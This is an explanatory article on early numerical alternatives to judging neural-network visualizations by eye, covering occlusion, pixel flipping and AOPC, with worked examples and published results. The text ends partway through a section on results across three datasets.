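# Early quantitative alternatives to visual inspection of neural network visualizations

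## Why was judging network visualizations by eye not enough?

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognizes images using a very large number of numerical weights learned from labeled examples. These networks became the dominant approach in computer vision after 2012. A reader can learn almost nothing from the weights about why a network labels one photograph "tabby" and another "keyboard". So from 2013 on, researchers published pictures showing what parts of a network respond to, or which pixels a prediction depended on. They judged most of these pictures by eye.

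Three early methods replaced visual judgment with numbers. In 2013, researchers covered parts of an image and recorded how the network's output changed. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers scored pixel-importance maps by removing pixels in the order each map ranked them. In 2017, a method called network dissection matched the internal parts of a network to concepts people had labeled in images.

### From pixels to class scores

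Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a typical network, modified from the one that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The winning network had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for second place. The input is a color image 224 pixels wide and high, and the output is a list of 1,000 probabilities, one per class of object. The first of the network's eight layers contains 96 filters, small blocks of weights that cover 7 by 7 pixels. The network slides each filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A high sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then sets negative sums to zero (rectification) and keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighborhood (max pooling). This produces 96 grids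 of 55 by 55 numbers. The next layers process those grids much as the first layer processed the image, and the last few combine the results into one score per class and convert the scores into probabilities.

A unit is one such filter in a layer. The grid of numbers it produces for one image is its activation map, often called a "feature map". The same filter passes over every position, as Hadji and Wildes explain in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), so the map records where a pattern occurs and how strongly.

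These methods produced two different kinds of picture. The first shows what a network or one of its parts responds to in general, and Olah and colleagues reserve the term "feature visualization" for it in *Feature Visualization* (2017). One can make such a picture by collecting the images that activate a unit most or by synthesizing a new image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman synthesized images for whole classes. They started from a blank image I and adjusted its pixels to maximize S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the class score and the second term keeps pixel values small. The second kind of picture, a heatmap, concerns one prediction about one photograph and gives each pixel a score for its importance to that prediction. Even an accurate picture of what a unit responds to may not show whether the unit mattered to a particular prediction.

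### Three ways to compute the picture

Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backward, a method they called deconvolution. To examine one activation, they fed in an image, set all other activations in that layer to zero, and passed the result back down through the layers. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighborhood, so they recorded the position of each maximum on the way up and returned the signal to those positions on the way down. They also rectified the descending signal and applied each filter flipped vertically and horizontally. The result is a patch of pixels that resembles a small piece of the original image. Starting from a class score instead produces a heatmap. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, observed that, apart from the starting value, the result depends on the individual image only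 through the recorded positions of the maxima. In a network without pooling, deconvolution therefore gives much the same picture for every image.

Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient saliency, which uses a straight-line approximation to the class score near a given image. The approximation has one slope for each pixel and color, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. The saliency of a pixel is the largest of its three color slopes, ignoring sign: max(|∂S/∂r|, |∂S/∂g|, |∂S/∂b|). A high value means that a tiny change in the pixel would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the computation is almost the same as deconvolution, differing only in how it handles rectification. Suppose the forward value at some point was −2, which rectification set to zero, and the backward signal arriving there is 3. The gradient method blocks the signal,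 because a small change to the −2 would still be rectified to zero and could not alter the output, but deconvolution passes the signal on. If the forward value is 2 and the backward signal is −3, the gradient method passes the −3 on and deconvolution sets it to zero. Guided backpropagation, a later hybrid, blocks the signal in both cases and produces the sharpest pictures of the three methods.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output score among the input pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, required that the total stay the same from layer to layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Their basic rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed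 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 6 and 2. If they contributed 3 and −1, they receive 12 and −4, which still add up to 8, and the negative share marks evidence against the class. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares become extremely large, and practical versions of the rule avoid this by conserving the total only approximately. Bach and colleagues also pointed out that conservation alone does not make a heatmap meaningful. They gave a rule that preserves the total exactly but assigns every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against it.

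Gradient saliency and LRP also measure different things. The gradient shows which changes would make a picture more or less of a car, while LRP is meant to explain the "car" score the picture already has. Their heatmaps of the same photograph can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

### How researchers judged the pictures

For a random sample of units, Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations back to pixels and printed them next to the image patches that had caused them. Judging by eye, they found that layer 2 seemed to respond to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects. The nine patches for one layer 5 unit had little in common, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded from the projections that it responded to the grass in the background. They may well be right, but a unit's nine strongest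 activations cannot show how it behaves on the thousands of other images. Other researchers also argued in the same year that random mixtures of units yield sets of images that look just as meaningful.

Visual inspection was useful. In pictures of the older network's first two layers, Zeiler and Fergus noticed that the filters covered little medium-scale detail and that moving them in overly large steps caused artifacts. They shrank the filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2, and classification improved. In this case, they could check what they saw by measuring accuracy, but most claims about what a picture meant were not followed by such a test.

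Researchers judged heatmaps by whether they matched expectations. Bach and colleagues trained a classifier to tell polygons from circles, found positive scores near the polygons and negative ones near the circles, and called the result plausible, though they also ran an early pixel-flipping experiment. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared methods on two photographs and saw clear progress, with guided backpropagation ahead because its pictures were the sharpest. By 2018, Hadji and Wildes considered it a major limitation of the whole approach that interpretation was subjective and typically done by the method's inventors.

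Researchers continued to rely on visual examples after the early years. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method of explanation, for images or other data. One in three gave only example cases as evidence. Examples invite cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that a picture can work like a Rorschach blot, in which researchers see what they already believe. Random selection, which Simonyan and colleagues used for the images behind their saliency maps, addresses cherry-picking but doesn't stop researchers from reading their own beliefs into the pictures.

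### Three heatmaps of a handwritten 3

Samek and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with three heatmaps for the same image of a handwritten 3. One has scores scattered randomly over the image, and any viewer would reject it. Another colors all the strokes of the digit equally and leaves the background blank. It looks tidy and correctly shows where the digit is, but it cannot explain why the answer was 3 rather than 8 or 9. An 8 has nearly the same strokes on its right side, and a 3 differs from it by being open on the left, where this heatmap is blank.

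The remaining heatmap, a relevance map, marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the gap on the left, where a stroke is missing. A blank area can be relevant because it helps rule out other digits. Bach and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied LRP to digits. The missing strokes on the left supported class 3 and counted as evidence against class 8 in the heatmap for that class.

The example shows that a neat outline can fail to explain a decision, but not that the relevance map succeeds. Samek and colleagues praised that map for matching human intuition, which is still a judgment by eye, though one informed by more thought about digits. For a network trained only to tell written-on paper from blank paper, the evenly colored digit might be the accurate map, and the subtle one might be wrong. Samek and colleagues themselves noted that a heatmap represents the basis for the classifier's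 decision, so it need not cover the object or match what a person would look at.

### Convincing and true

A viewer who approves of a heatmap conflates whether it makes sense to a person with whether it accurately describes the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness. They write about language processing, but the terms apply equally well to images.

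A visualization can look right without accurately describing the model, and it can be accurate but look wrong. When Bach and colleagues applied LRP to an older type of image classifier, blue sky seemed to contribute to the label "airplane". Someone who expects the airplane to be highlighted would rate that map poorly, though it may accurately show that the classifier relies on the sky. As Nauta and colleagues note, an odd-looking explanation can come from a flaw in the model or in the explanation method, and people can't tell which by looking at it.

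The opposite case, a clear picture with little connection to the network's decision, turned out to be common. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) took a trained network and a photograph of a tabby cat and computed heatmaps for several randomly chosen classes. Gradient saliency gave noisy maps that changed greatly with the class, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation gave clean maps that hardly changed. The clean maps looked like the cat because they were largely copies of the input image. Nie, Zhang and Patel showed mathematically that, in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image whatever the class, and that max pooling makes deconvolution behave in nearly the same way.

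Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found something similar by experiment. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the heatmaps. Guided backpropagation did not change, even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, although the signed ranking of pixels lost its correlation with the original almost at once. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Plain gradient saliency passed the test, but the method that had produced the sharpest images in 2016 was among those that failed.

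In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show the same gap in newer networks. They tested seven heatmap methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. In their example of a malignant scan, every method that computes a map for a particular class highlighted the lesion. They then hid parts of the test scans in the order each map ranked them and measured how much of the network's confidence remained, where lower scores are better. The two best methods scored 0.336, the worst 0.447 and a random order 0.512. These scores are imperfect too, since the ranking of methods changed with the way the parts were hidden, but a radiologist who only checked that the maps highlighted the lesion would have missed the differences.

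Asking more people to judge a visualization does not establish that it is accurate. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated gradient saliency maps on two statements: that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. Careful ratings like these measure plausibility better than one researcher's impression does. However, the students could not tell whether the maps were accurate, because they had nothing to check them against.

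### Four questions for a number

A number can mislead as much as a picture, and four questions help in judging one: what quantity the method computes, what control the result is compared with, what is still left to human judgment, and what else could produce the same number. A control is a ranking or picture that doesn't depend on the network, such as a random order or the output of an edge detector. Leavitt and Morcos complain that many heatmap studies lacked a null hypothesis, a statement of what one would see if the method revealed nothing, and a control provides one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on a newer kind of explanation must likewise be able to refute it.

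Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in ImageNet's 2013 localization contest, in which a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. With five guesses allowed per image, their error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winning program had learned from location labels and theirs had not. They also compared the result with their own entry from the year before, at 50.0%, but not with a control, such as a box in the middle of every image. The score still depended on human judgment because people had drawn the correct boxes. Those boxes enclosed whole objects, so the score favored maps that covered the object, whether or not the prediction depended on all of it. A separate program had also spread each map across areas of similar color before anyone drew a box, so some of the credit must go to that program. Part of the error probably had nothing to do with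 the maps, since on a different set of ImageNet images the network's five guesses missed the right class 17.7% of the time.

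## What does covering part of an image measure?

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph, a method researchers call occlusion, to find out whether their network located the object or relied on the surroundings. They put a grey square over one part of the photograph, ran the network on the altered image, and repeated this with the square in new positions until it had covered every part. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the activity of one layer 5 unit, summed over its activation map. They chose the unit that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

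Each point on the resulting maps represents one position of the square. If S(x) is the probability of the correct class for photograph x, and x′ is the same photograph with the square in place, the effect of covering that position is S(x) − S(x′). Unlike gradient saliency, occlusion measures the effect of a large change to a whole region. It also works without access to the network's weights, but it requires running the network once per position.

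### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus published three examples. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a tennis ball, the strongest layer 5 unit responded to the dog's face, and covering the face reduced both the unit's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face covered and the ball visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. In a photograph with several objects, the strongest unit responded to faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

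The car example alone shows that a layer's most active unit can respond to one thing while the prediction depends on another, but three examples can't show how often this happens. Zeiler and Fergus nevertheless concluded that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and does not just use the broad scene. The three maps fit that conclusion, but the paper reports no average over a test set to support it.

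Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to check their deconvolution pictures. For the same photographs, they projected the strongest unit's activation back to pixels and compared the location of the resulting picture with the map of the unit's activity. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the picture. They took this as validation of their other deconvolution pictures as well.

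The pictures could have failed this test, since the activity might have dropped when a different part of the image was covered. But the test checks only a picture's location, not its content, so a plain crop of the photograph from the same place would also have passed. The recorded positions of the maxima also tend to put the picture in roughly the right area. And three of the 256 activation maps in layer 5 are weak evidence for all the pictures from layers 2 to 5.

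### Five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus combined occlusion results from several images into one number only once. They wanted to know whether the network treats the left eye of one dog as the same part as the left eye of another, although nobody had labeled eyes for it. They took five randomly drawn photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For each image i, they subtracted the layer's values for the covered image from its values for the original:

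εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

They kept only the sign of each difference, and counted how often the signs disagreed between two dogs:

Δ = Σ H(sign(εᵢ), sign(εⱼ)), summed over all pairs of different images i and j

H is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two lists differ. If covering the left eye changes four values by (+, −, 0, +) in one dog and by (+, +, 0, +) in another, the lists differ in one place out of four, or 0.25. A low score means that covering the part had a consistent effect. As a control, Zeiler and Fergus covered random parts of the dogs. The published scores are means:

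| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, both eyes score clearly lower than random parts. The nose also scores lower, but its range overlaps with that of the random parts. In layer 7, the differences nearly disappear, perhaps because the upper layers separate one breed from another, as Zeiler and Fergus suggest.

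The control makes this a better experiment than the three photographs, but the gap could have two other causes. Lists of random plus and minus signs would disagree about half the time, so scores near 0.1 probably mean that most values did not change and their signs agreed at zero. A patch that disturbs fewer values would then get a lower score, whether or not the network matches eyes with eyes. Position could also explain the gap, because layer 5 keeps a rough grid of the image and the eyes of dogs facing the camera tend to fall in similar places. If the random patches fell in different places from dog to dog, they would have changed different parts of the grid. Random patches at the same position in every photograph would have been a stricter control.

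Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, called the earlier visualizations heuristic and tested whether a network's layers contain information about object parts. They used 20 categories of object with hand-marked points such as eyes and wheels, and trained simple classifiers to name a marked point from the network's values at that location. Classifiers using layer 4 were 56% accurate, compared with 51% for the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image patches. The layers therefore do contain information about parts, which supports Zeiler and Fergus's conclusion, but the experiment doesn't show that Zeiler and Fergus's score measured the same thing.

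### The region a unit responds to

A unit's theoretical receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it, and it follows from the network's design. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used occlusion to measure how much of that region affects the unit in practice. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they selected the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000. They covered part of each image with an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels and moved the patch in steps of 3 pixels, producing about 5,000 altered copies per image. Then they mapped the changes in the unit's activation, centered each map on the place where the unit had responded most, and averaged the maps.

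In the last convolutional layer, after pooling, the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide. The measured field averaged 72 pixels in the scene network and 70 in the ImageNet network, about a seventh of the theoretical area. In the first layer, the theoretical and measured widths were nearly the same (19 and about 18 pixels). The measured widths apply only to the images that activate a unit most strongly and to one patch size, 11 pixels. A patch that small may not disturb a unit's response to something large, in which case the true region is wider than the estimate.

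Zhou and colleagues used these regions to find out what the units respond to. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them the 60 images that activated a unit most, each cut down to the region the unit responded to. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple colors and lines to whole scenes. Each set also contained three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit an answer.

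A unit's precision was the percentage of images that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer exceeded 75%, and Zhou and colleagues kept only those when they counted the units in each group. Early layers had more units for colors and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, which was trained without object labels, 15 of the 256 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, while 115 did not detect objects. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart, and at only 0.54 with how common it was.

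Precision quantifies what had been one researcher's impression, but people still name the concept and judge which images fit it. It also covers only the top 60 images, so a unit with 90% precision for "lamp" may fail to respond to most lamps. Zeiler and Fergus's nine strongest activations have the same limitation.

### Sampled content in place of the patch

Zhou and colleagues used random pixels because a patch of a single color has sharp edges, which a network may treat as a feature. Grün and colleagues found that the color of the patch also affects which regions appear important. Part of any fall in the score may therefore come from how strange the altered image looks. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, tried to avoid this by filling the region with plausible content. They wanted to know what the network would predict if the content of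 a region w were unknown:

p(c | x without w) = Σ p(w | rest of x) · p(c | rest of x, w)

The sum runs over everything the region could contain, with each possibility weighted by how likely it is given the rest of the image. This sum can't be computed for real photographs, so the method approximates it. Given the pixels in a thin border around a 10 by 10 patch, it models the pixels inside with a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve for many related quantities). It then draws 10 samples and averages the network's predictions. A pixel's final score is its average score over all the patches that contain it.

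They measured the change as "weight of evidence", the difference in the log₂ of the odds, p/(1 − p). If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1, a loss of 3.2 bits. If it falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the odds fall from 999 to 99, a loss of 3.3 bits, although the probability drops by only 0.009. A negative value means that the region was evidence against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face supported the prediction and parts of the body counted against it, probably because the network treated them as evidence for its second choice, white wolf.

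Sampling changes what the map measures. As Zintgraf and colleagues point out, a pixel scores highly only if it affects the prediction and is hard to predict from its neighbors. Suppose a network recognizes airplanes by the blue sky around them. The samples for a patch of sky would mostly be blue sky too, so the patch would score near zero.

The map also depends on whether it measures a class's raw score or its probability. Zintgraf and colleagues made both kinds of map for three subspecies of elephant. The raw-score maps looked alike, since the subspecies share most of their features, while the probability maps differed and showed that the ears were crucial. Because the probabilities for all classes add up to 1, the probability of one class can fall either because its own score fell or because another class's score rose. Similarly, in the Pomeranian example, the probability of "tennis ball"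 could rise without any new evidence for a ball.

Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) evaluated their maps by eye and gave no score for accuracy. They chose most of their examples from a small set and added 34 random ones in an appendix. Their method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that a model of the immediate surroundings misses the context of the whole image, which makes the samples less realistic.

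### The size of the patch

Whoever makes an occlusion map must choose the patch size, and the right choice depends on the size of the object, which the map should help to find. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a black image 224 pixels wide and made occlusion maps with patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the maps for the three smallest patches were blank, because enough of the ball always remained visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball, because a larger patch overlaps the ball at more positions. A 5-pixel patch overlaps a 19-pixel ball at 23 horizontal positions, and a 53-pixel patch overlaps it at 71.

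Photographs gave similar results. Across 1,735 ImageNet images, Bansal and colleagues found that occlusion maps changed more with patch size than the maps from two other heatmap methods changed with their settings. Changing the patch size by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, left the maps looking almost identical, but the score for how well they located the object varied by about 10% of its average. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph for which the map concentrates on the main subject only with larger patches.

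Zintgraf and colleagues found that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, though they had expected none. Larger windows gave smoother maps, which were not simply averages of the finer ones. A map made with one patch size therefore measures how much regions of that size matter. Zeiler and Fergus published maps for only one size of square, so their examples don't show whether the wheel would still matter more than the text with a different size.

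### When either of two cues is enough

Imagine a photograph of two identical zebras and a network that outputs 1 if at least one zebra is visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either zebra alone leaves the output at 1, so the occlusion map is blank. Covering both reduces the output to 0, so the prediction depended entirely on regions that the map scores as irrelevant.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, give the same example in symbols, with a third feature that is absent. The output is max(1, 1, 0) = 1, and removing any one feature changes it by 0, so the two features that support the answer score the same as the one that does not. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, construct a two-input network with the same problem. They note that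 it affects Zintgraf's method as well as Zeiler and Fergus's, since filling one region with realistic content leaves the spare evidence in another intact. The gradient is also zero in this case, so gradient saliency fails too.

Occlusion can also overstate importance. If the network needed both zebras, covering either one would remove the whole score, so the two effects would add up to 2 for an output of 1. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the score among features by averaging the effect of adding each one over every possible order. If either zebra is enough, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If both are necessary, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each zebra gets ½ in both cases, so the shares add up to the output but, unlike the occlusion effects, don't show whether one zebra would have been enough.

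Gu and Tresp found this kind of redundancy in real networks. They took a photograph of two zebras, removed a head or part of a body, and tested five well-known networks. The largest fall in the probability of "zebra" was from 0.9805 to 0.9711. Some of this stability can come from converting scores into probabilities. If the score for "zebra" is 9.2 points above that of the only other class, its probability is 0.9999, and if covering a region halves the gap to 4.6, the probability is still 0.99. Weight of evidence would reflect the smaller gap. But the problem persisted in some of the networks when Gu and Tresp used raw scores, so the conversion cannot be the only cause.

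In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided each of 50,000 ImageNet images into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for small sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence with the rest of the image blanked or blurred. For about 80% of the images, 10 squares or fewer were enough, or about a fifth of the area. Their widest search found two or more such regions with no squares in common in about 18% of the images, and in at least 31% if the regions could share one square. They also report an average of about two separate regions per image, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown. Even the 18% figure means that many images contain redundant evidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes cases in which a small patch was enough for the right classification, yet removing it did not reduce the network's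 confidence.

Keeping a region tests whether it is sufficient, and covering it tests whether it is necessary. Zhou and colleagues had already tested sufficiency by removing labeled objects from scenes one by one, each time choosing the object whose removal lowered the score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases and the window in 21%.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested whether the effects of separate patches add up. They replaced patches spread across the image with their average color, one at a time and then all together, and correlated the sum of the single effects on the raw score with the joint effect. In VGG-16, patches more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction, so single-patch maps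 describe them less completely. However, the correlation would be perfect even if the single effects always added up to half the joint effect.

Ancona and colleagues ran a similar test with randomly chosen groups of pixels or other inputs. In every experiment, as the groups grew, the scores from covering inputs one at a time became a poorer match for the joint effect of removing the whole group. They also proved that none of the methods they studied, including occlusion, can match the joint effect for groups of every size unless the network behaves linearly. A better choice of patch can't remove that limit, because one number per input can't represent interactions between inputs. In one of their examples, a handwritten 0, they deleted pixels in the order given by single-pixel occlusion and in the order given by integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image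 to the real one. The occlusion order reduced the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had reduced it more.

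## How does removing pixels in ranked order score a heatmap?

Ancona and colleagues deleted the pixels of a handwritten 0 in two competing orders, using a test that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. The test changes an image's pixels in the order a heatmap ranks them and records how fast the network's output falls. If the prediction depends on the highest-scoring pixels, changing those first should make the output fall quickly.

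### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues called the test pixel flipping. They ran it on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, using a network with three hidden layers that classified 99.2% of the digits correctly. They scaled the pixel values from −1 (white) to 1 (black), and nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to one of those values. They flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which turns black into white and white into black.

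They computed LRP heatmaps for 1,011 images of a 3 and 983 images of a 4, flipped the pixels in several orders, and averaged the network's predictions over the images. The prediction for the correct digit fell sharply when they began with the highest-scored pixels, but slowly when they began with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. Averages over all ten digits showed the same difference. In individual examples, they flipped 1% of the pixels at a time until the predicted digit changed, and found that the new digit depended on the handwriting as well as the original digit.

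Negative LRP scores are supposed to mark evidence against a class, so Bach and colleagues tested them separately. They took images of a 3, computed the heatmap for class 8, and flipped the pixels that counted most against 8. Partway through, the network classified the altered images as 8. For images of a 4, the same procedure raised the prediction of "9" only moderately, because the flips produced a noisy blob on top of a stick.

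These results show that the order of the LRP scores contains information about the network, but not that LRP is better than any other method, since Bach and colleagues compared groups of pixels within LRP's own heatmaps. Flipping pixels can add information as well as remove it. Blackening the gap on the left of a 3 draws the missing strokes of an 8, so the prediction of "3" falls partly because the image now contains evidence for another digit.

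### Why not score a heatmap against the object's outline?

Bach and colleagues deliberately avoided the easier test of outlining the object by hand and measuring how much of the heatmap falls inside. In one experiment that shows why, they flipped only blank pixels, starting with those that had the highest positive scores. The prediction for the correct digit fell quickly, and the 3s turned into 8s. A score based on outlines would have penalized the heatmap for marking those pixels, even though the network depended on them.

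In photographs, an object's surroundings can be evidence too, and Bach and colleagues mention bottles as a clue to a dining table. An outline also treats every pixel of the object alike, but a small part such as an eye may matter as much to the classification as a large surface.

Bach and colleagues warned that pixel flipping does not transfer directly to photographs. Most pixels in a photograph have no natural opposite, and no single replacement hides everything. A grey box covers a flower well but not a grey road or a koala's fur, so each category might need a different mask. The researchers also acknowledged that digits gave their method a mild advantage, because a network can learn digits well and what it learns is probably closer to what people look for than it would be for natural scenes. They wrote that it was unclear how to evaluate a heatmap beyond looking at it, and offered pixel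 flipping as a starting point that could complement human judgment.

### From single pixels to squares

Samek and colleagues extended the test to color photographs later in 2015, under the name region perturbation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for the class the network predicts, divide the image into small squares, and rank the squares from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace all the pixels in the top-ranked square with random colors and run the network on the altered image.
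3. Keep that square as it is, replace the next one in the ranking, and run the network again. Continue until L squares are gone.
4. Subtract each output from the output for the original image, and average these drops over all the steps and all the images.

In symbols, the ranking is a list of locations r₁, r₂, …, r_L, and the altered images follow from one another:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

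The function g replaces the contents of one square. The score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here f is the network's output for the predicted class, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher AOPC means the output fell further or sooner. Samek and colleagues call this order of removal "most relevant first", or MoRF. The test needs no labels because it uses the class the network predicts, whether or not that prediction is correct.

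Their squares were 9 pixels wide and did not overlap, so each covered 0.157% of the image. They replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated this 10 times to reduce the effect of the random colors. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three datasets, then ran the test again with the squares in random order as a control. Running two such configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

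In *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned*, the 2017 journal version of the paper, Samek et al. explain that they chose the size of the squares because one hundred of them cover a substantial part of the image and their width is close to that of the networks' filters. They drew the colors from a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely, because they wanted a square to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the output. Filling the squares with realistic content, as Zintgraf and colleagues did, would have made the result depend on the model that generates the content. Random colors produce images unlike any real photograph, which Samek et al. intended, but this leaves it unclear why the output falls.

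### An AOPC worked out by hand

Suppose a network gives the predicted class an output of 0.9, and a tester replaces three squares, first in the order of a heatmap and then in random order:

| Squares replaced | Output, heatmap order | Drop | Output, random order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
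| Average drop (AOPC) | | 0.425 | | 0.0875 |

The heatmap scores 0.425 and the random order 0.0875. The difference, 0.3375, is the more useful number, because replacing any part of an image with random colors may lower the output somewhat. Samek and colleagues therefore plotted their results relative to the random order.

The AOPC depends on the order in which squares are removed as well as on which squares are chosen. Another heatmap might select the same three squares but rank the most important one last, giving outputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The final image is just as damaged, but the AOPC is only 0.275. The sizes of the heatmap's scores have no effect beyond determining the order. A map that gives three squares scores of 100, 2 and 1 gets the same AOPC as one that gives them 3, 2 and 1, although the two maps describe the prediction very differently.

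Because the squares stay replaced, the test can detect some of the redundant evidence that occlusion misses. In the earlier example, where either of two zebras was enough for an output of 1, suppose that each zebra fills one square and the background fills a third. Ranking both zebras first gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.5, while ranking the background between them gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.25.

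Redundancy can still affect the result. For example, an output might be 0.6 if cue A or cue B is present, plus 0.4 if cue C is present. Removing the cues in the order A, B, C gives outputs of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, and an AOPC of 0.4. The order C, A, B gives 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and an AOPC of 0.45. The test favors the heatmap that ranks C first because C has no substitute. A test that keeps only one cue would favor A over C, because A alone gives an output of 0.6 and C alone gives 0.4.

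Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between several standard criteria, including one that removes the features an explanation selects and one that keeps only those features. They conclude that the choice of criterion is not a neutral measurement decision and needs its own justification.

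### Results on three datasets

Samek and colleagues used two networks of the same design, both trained by other researchers. One classified objects in ImageNet images. The other classified scenes and was trained on about 2.4 million labeled photographs from the MIT Places collection. They tested the scene network on new images from MIT Places and from SUN397, a separate collection of scenes.

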